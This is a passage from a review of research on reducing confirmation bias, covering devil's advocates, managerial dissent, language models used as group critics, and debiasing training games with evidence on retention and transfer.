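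In that earlier study, participants did not know what the devil's advocate really believed. Nemeth and colleagues therefore tested three versions in 2001, in which participants knew that the advocate agreed with the assigned position, knew that the advocate disagreed, or did not know either way. Judged by the number and quality of solutions people produced, a sincere minority was more effective than all three kinds of devil's advocate, including the one who believed the position. Assigning the role seems to weaken an argument even when the speaker believes it. In Behavioral Scientist's *Stop Playing Devil's Advocate, and Other Advice for Better Decision Making*, Nemeth suggests that this is because people can't really argue with someone who is pretending.

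The main reply is that sincere dissenters are not always available. When everyone at the bakery likes the supermarket plan, the managers have to choose between an assigned critic and no critic. The experiments by Schweiger and his colleagues support using the critic, at least for the quality of the decision. Their procedure also required the group to revise its plan in response to the criticism, not just listen to it.

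Managers can also check whether anyone already disagrees before they appoint a devil's advocate. If members write down their preferences before a meeting, a minority view is harder to overlook. The organiser can then include people who prefer different options, much as Schulz-Hardt and his colleagues did when they formed their mixed groups.

### Real disagreement among managers

Samba, Van Knippenberg and Miller (2018), in *The impact of strategic dissent on organizational outcomes*, combined data from 78 articles and found that disagreement over strategy among top managers was associated with worse outcomes for firms. The opposite might be expected if sincere dissent improves decisions. Disagreement was also associated with poor relationships among managers and with disruption in how they shared and combined information.

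This is a serious problem for anyone who recommends real dissent based on laboratory results alone, but it does not show that dissent caused the damage. Researchers can't easily assign top managers to disagree, and a failing strategy can itself cause disagreement. The disagreements also differed from those in the laboratory, where strangers argued over a hiring case for an hour, had no budgets or promotions at stake, and didn't have to work together the following week.

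The two sets of findings are compatible. Disagreement may lead a group to search for information more evenly on one decision, while years of disagreement about the firm's direction make managers less willing to share what they know. The lower satisfaction in the 1986 experiment may be an early sign of that harm. A limited debate with an agreed end might avoid some of it, but the 78 articles do not test this because they concern managers' own differences, not organised debates.

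### AI as the critic

Giving the critic's job to a language model would spare group members from becoming unpopular. Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate*, tried this with groups that predicted whether criminal defendants would reoffend. The groups received predictions from a separate AI system that was unreliable for some defendants. A chatbot that challenged those predictions and replied to the group's arguments helped people better judge when to rely on the predictions. A chatbot that challenged the majority opinion, which is the usual job of a devil's advocate, had no significant effect on that judgment. The chatbots ran on GPT-3.5, a far weaker model than current ones.

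*LLM Facilitation of Group Decision-Making* (Córdova, Chiang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5 as a facilitator in an experiment with 138 groups of three. Each group had to choose the best of three job candidates by combining what its members knew. GPT-5, which did not know the right answer, summarised the discussion, encouraged quiet members to speak, and argued for an alternative when the group seemed to be agreeing too quickly. Of the 92 groups with this help, 52 chose correctly (56.5%), compared with 15 of the 46 groups without it (32.6%).

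Córdova and colleagues did not test the devil's advocate separately, so the summaries or the encouragement may account for the gain. Each member's information pointed to a different candidate, so the groups had reasons to disagree before the model intervened. A group counted as correct only if all three members voted for the best candidate. Groups with the model were much more likely to vote unanimously, so the model may have improved results partly by helping members agree rather than by making them more critical of their first choice.

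## Training games, and whether their gains last and carry over

Training aims to give people a habit they will use on their own, so that they don't depend on an instruction to consider the opposite or a critic in the meeting. To judge whether it works, researchers need to measure both retention (whether an improvement is still present weeks or months later) and transfer (whether it appears on problems and in settings unlike those used in training).

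Daniel Kahneman, a founder of research on errors of judgment, doubted that training could achieve this. In a 2018 interview quoted in PsyPost's *Rewiring decision making*, he said that long training might teach people to reason when something cues them to. But "the world doesn't provide cues", and most people forget the rules in the heat of an argument, he said.

### How the game trains people

Most training against bias draws on four procedures that Fischhoff proposed in *Debiasing* (1982), a review of attempts to reduce hindsight bias and overconfidence. A trainer can warn people that a bias exists, explain which way it pushes their judgments, give them feedback on their own judgments, or coach them at length with feedback and practice. For confirmation bias, the explanation might be that people tend to ask questions that suit their first guess. With feedback, a trainee might learn that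 she chose such a question six of the last eight times. With coaching, she would also learn another method and practise it.

Early attempts at training had little success. IARPA, an agency that funds research for the US intelligence services, later paid for a set of training games. *Debiasing Decisions* (Morewedge, Yoon and colleagues, 2015) tested one of them, "Missing: The Pursuit of Terry Hughes", which uses all four procedures. The player is an amateur detective looking for a missing neighbour who is caught up in a fraud at the drug company where she works.

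*Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* (Sellier, Scopelliti and Morewedge, 2019) describes a game with three levels, each of which alternates between play and teaching. During play, the detective makes decisions based on limited evidence, and eight of these decisions across the game invite confirmation bias. At the end of each level, experts define the bias and give real examples, such as intelligence analysts' conclusion before the Iraq War that Iraq had weapons of mass destruction. Players learn how biased their own decisions were and how they could have avoided the bias. They then solve practice problems and find out immediately whether they were right.

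The game also covers the bias blind spot, which is the tendency to think oneself less biased than other people, and the fundamental attribution error, which is the tendency to explain people's actions by their character and overlook their situation.

### The four-card task and two others

The game teaches players about confirmation bias with three tasks. The best known is a card puzzle that Peter Wason published in 1968. In a common version, four cards show A, K, 4 and 7, and each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The solver must work out which cards they need to turn over to test the rule that every card with a vowel has an even number on its back.

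Many people choose A and 4. The A is correct, because an odd number on its back would break the rule. But turning over the 4 is pointless, because the rule allows both vowels and consonants to have an even number. The K can't break the rule either. People miss the 7, which would break the rule if it had a vowel on its back.

Players learn the general principle that testing a claim of the form "if P, then Q" means looking for a case of P without Q. For example, a manager who believes that every project with an experienced leader succeeds should check whether any failed project had an experienced leader, because successful projects can't disprove the belief.

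In another task, a cook has made a good cake using margarine, honey and brown flour in place of the usual ingredients, and suspects that the honey made it good. The game teaches players to replace the honey with sugar and keep the margarine and brown flour, which tests whether the cake would have been just as good without honey. The tempting choice, keeping the honey and changing something else, would not test this. In the third task, the interview from the 1984 study, players learn to ask questions that could show the stranger is not the type they suspect.

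In all three tasks, players choose what to test and have no personal stake in the answer. Unlike participants in the death-penalty experiments, they don't rate evidence about something they care about. Mistakes in the card puzzle may also have a simpler cause than confirmation bias. People may pick A and 4 because those cards match the words "vowel" and "even" in the rule. Someone could therefore master the puzzle without becoming more willing to doubt their own beliefs.

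### What remained after eight weeks

Morewedge and colleagues randomly assigned people in Pittsburgh to play the game, which took about an hour, or to watch a half-hour training video about the same three biases. The video warned viewers about each bias, acted out examples and suggested ways to avoid it, but provided no feedback or practice. Everyone took a bias test before the training, immediately afterwards, and online eight weeks later. The experimenters rotated three versions of the test among participants, so an easier final test would not explain an improvement.

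In all, 243 people finished the laboratory session, 160 with the game and 83 with the video, and 196 completed the final test. The table shows how far their confirmation bias fell from its level before training.

| Training and questions | Effect straight after (*d*) | Effect after eight weeks (*d*) |
|---|---|---|
| Game, all confirmation bias questions | 1.09 | 0.58 |
| Game, kinds of question it taught | 0.78 | 0.24 |
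| Game, kinds of question it did not teach | 0.79 | 0.65 |
| Video, all confirmation bias questions | 0.38 | 0.26 |

The game's effect fell by nearly half but was still medium-sized after eight weeks, while the video's effect was small throughout. These effect sizes measure changes within the same people, so they are not directly comparable with effect sizes for differences between separate groups.

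Morewedge and colleagues also report that bias fell by 46% right after the game and was still 35% lower eight weeks later, compared with 19% and 20% for the video. These percentages average all three biases, and confirmation bias fell less than average. After eight weeks, the game's effect on the combined score was 1.11, almost twice its effect on confirmation bias alone.

Viewers of the video learned more about the biases than players of the game did. On a separate test of recognising biases and telling them apart, scored from 0 to 100, the viewers' average rose from 35 to 69 and the players' from 36 to 59. But the video reduced bias less than the game did, so being able to recognise a bias is not enough to avoid it.

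Feedback and practice may explain the game's advantage, but the game was also twice as long and taught formal methods of testing a hypothesis. In *Decision Making Can Be Improved Through Observational Learning*, Yoon, Scopelliti and Morewedge (2020) found that people who only watched someone else play a sequel about other biases improved more than people who only took the test twice. The watchers saw feedback on another person's choices, so people may not need feedback on their own choices to improve.

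The best evidence of transfer in this experiment is that people improved on kinds of questions they hadn't been taught. In one kind, they worked on Wason's 2, 4, 6 puzzle. In another, they chose between a detailed description and a sparse one, and in a third, they judged from a set of cases whether two things go together.

Oddly, the gains faded most on the tasks players had practised, where they should have done best if they had remembered their lessons. *Is it time for studying real-life debiasing?* (Aczel, Bago and colleagues, 2015) describes the opposite pattern in an earlier experiment on statistical reasoning. Straight after training, people did equally well in the subject they had trained on and in another, but two weeks later they did better in the one they had trained on. The pattern in the game's results may be partly due to chance, since the taught and untaught questions did not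 differ reliably after eight weeks once Morewedge and colleagues adjusted for people's starting scores.

Practice at taking the test could also explain some of the improvement, and the experiment had no untrained group to measure it. But players were less biased than viewers after eight weeks, and both groups had taken the same tests, so practice can't account for the game's whole effect. Practice could account for the video's small effect. It might also explain the gains on untaught questions, because Morewedge and colleagues report those only for players, which leaves no viewer results to compare them with.

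Dropout is a smaller problem. About a fifth of each group missed the final test, so dropout probably did not create the difference between game and video. The experimenters also compared those who returned with their own earlier scores. But people willing to complete another test may also take training more seriously.

Four of the six authors helped make the game, which gave them an interest in its success. They report that outside analysts checked the data and confirmed the results, though they cite only a personal communication. Such a check can catch mistakes in the analysis but can't make up for a missing control group.

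The same analysts later helped to run a separate evaluation, published as *Teaching Decision Making With Serious Games* (Rhodes, Kopecky and colleagues, 2017). It compared five of the IARPA games, including "Missing", with a training video and a video on an unrelated subject. *Retention and Transfer of Cognitive Bias Mitigation Interventions* (Korteling, Gerritsma and Toet, 2021) reports that people who watched the unrelated video were also less biased at the eight-week test, but their bias had fallen less than the players' had. Four of the five games outperformed the training video at that point. In a second experiment with three games, none still outperformed it after twelve weeks.

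This is good evidence that the games do more than give people practice at the test. But Rhodes and colleagues combined the scores for several biases, so their results don't show how much of the benefit was for confirmation bias.

### An unannounced business case

To test whether the gains carried over, Sellier and colleagues offered the game to graduate business students at HEC Paris as training in managerial decisions. The test was a business case that the students worked on in one of their ordinary courses, with a different instructor. Nobody told them it was connected to the game.

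In the case, each student runs a motor racing team and must decide whether to enter a race. Withdrawing is certain to cost the team money, while racing looks profitable unless the engine fails. One graph shows the temperatures at which engines failed in the past and seems to show no clear pattern. Another graph, drawn to a different scale, shows the temperatures at which engines did not fail. Only a student who compares the two will see that the engine is almost certain to fail in that day's cold. The case is modelled on the decision to launch the space shuttle Challenger.

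Of the 290 students analyzed, 182 had played the game before the case and 108 had not. Among the trained students, 58.8% chose to race, the worse option, compared with 72.2% of the untrained students. The difference is 13.4 percentage points, or 19% of the untrained rate. The abstract first gave the reduction as 29%, but the journal's page for *Debiasing Training Improves Decision Making in the Field* now gives 19%. With groups of this size, the true difference could plausibly be between about 2 and 24 points.

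The students picked a session from a timetable covering 20 days instead of being randomly assigned to groups, and those whose session came before the case counted as trained. More eager or careful students may have signed up for earlier sessions. The trained students did score somewhat higher on a short test of whether people stop to question an answer that seems obvious, although the training itself might have caused that.

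Sellier and colleagues checked for this problem. The difference between trained and untrained students remained after adjusting for scores on that test, grades, work experience, gender and command of English. It also remained among the 94 students who played the game within three days before or after the case, who should have been more alike. Of these, 48.0% of the trained students chose to race, compared with 72.7% of the untrained. These checks make self-selection a less likely explanation, but random assignment would have been more convincing. The researchers also did not register their analysis plan in advance.

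The students' written reasons suggest how the training might have worked. Trained students gave fewer arguments for racing (1.45 on average, compared with 2.07) but not reliably more arguments against it. This differs from the usual account of considering the opposite, in which people think of more contrary reasons. But the students were justifying a choice, so their reasons may not show how they made it.

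The game may also simply have made students more cautious, which would lead them to withdraw whether or not they had understood the graphs. Trained students were less confident in their decisions, but the difference in choices was still barely statistically significant after adjusting for confidence. In their written answers, they made no more arguments about temperature than untrained students did, even though temperature is the key to the case. That measure counted arguments on either side, so it can't show who had read the graphs correctly. A second case in which the evidence favoured the bolder choice would help to distinguish better reasoning from caution.

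The evidence on retention is weaker still. Most of the trained students had played no more than 11 days before the case, and 56.8% of them chose to race. Another 57 had played at least 43 days before it, and 63.2% of them did. Sellier and colleagues take the lack of a reliable difference between the two groups as a sign that the effect lasted. But the rate among the 57 was only 9 points lower than among the untrained students, a gap that could easily be chance in groups this small. The results are compatible with a lasting effect but can't establish one on their own.

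### Evidence from other training

Few other studies have tested retention or transfer. Korteling and colleagues screened 52 studies and kept only 12. All 12 tested people at least two weeks after training, but none waited longer than twelve weeks, and only the racing study tested transfer to behaviour in a realistic new setting. The reviewers found too little evidence to conclude that such training substantially improves real-life decisions.

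The 19% in the racing study is the relative difference between the groups, not the share of students who showed transfer, as Korteling and colleagues take it to be. The study can't show which students the training changed. Their stronger objection is that players may have learned a "trick" for testing hypotheses, without any change in their wider tendency to favour what they believe. The racing case counts against the narrowest version of this idea, because it looks nothing like the card puzzle. But it is also a hypothesis-testing problem, and the students had no long-held beliefs about the racing team.

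More training may help people retain what they learn. In several studies that Korteling and colleagues review, people who played a game twice showed less confirmation bias weeks later than people who played it once, although a different game brought no such benefit.

Aczel and colleagues gave 100 Hungarian students three hours of training on ten biases, left 54 untrained, and found little lasting improvement. For some biases, the trained students only learned what the bias was and how to avoid it. For others, they also compared stories to find the error the stories shared. Four weeks later, only a combined score for four statistical errors had improved, and only the students who had compared stories about those errors did reliably better than the untrained group. The study suggests that training can fade quickly, but it did not directly test the remedy for confirmation bias, which was not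 among the ten. The test was also crude, with only one question per bias.

Two studies from 2025 tried shorter courses on working professionals. *Debiasing training reduces confirmation bias in national risk analysts* (Heerma van Voss, Yoon and colleagues, 2025) tested a session of about 40 minutes on 71 people who assess dangers such as floods and terrorism for a European government, and on 118 master's students. The session consisted of a short lecture and the racing case, which participants now worked through together as a lesson. Immediately afterwards, both groups showed less confirmation bias on questions like the card and cake tasks, whether or not the questions were about national risks.

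The analysts began less biased than the students but improved by a similar amount. After the session, they still gave biased answers to more than a third of the questions. Heerma van Voss and colleagues had no untrained group, so some of the improvement may have come from practice. They also did not test anyone later. Three of the researchers had worked on the earlier studies of the game.

Borowa, Rebouças de Almeida and Wiese (2025), in *Debiasing Architectural Decision-Making*, used a task closer to real work. They recruited pairs of people who had built a software system together, some professionals and some students. One member of each pair, chosen at random, attended an hour-long workshop and learned to list several solutions and to name a drawback and a risk of each, while the other took a break. Later the same day, each person separately thought aloud about how to improve the pair's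 system, and researchers who did not know who had attended the workshop counted the biased statements.

In the 16 pairs of the main experiment, people who had attended the workshop made significantly fewer statements showing anchoring or excessive optimism. Only confirmation bias did not fall significantly. Statements showing it averaged 3.25 without the workshop and 2.44 with it, according to the figures for individual pairs (the summary table gives 2.24 rather than 2.44). One pair, with 21 such statements without the workshop and 6 with it, accounts for more than the whole difference.

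Sixteen pairs are too few to rule out a real benefit, but confirmation bias may also be harder to reduce when people are judging their own work. One professional who had just attended the workshop refused to consider splitting up part of the system because they and a colleague had already defined it that way.
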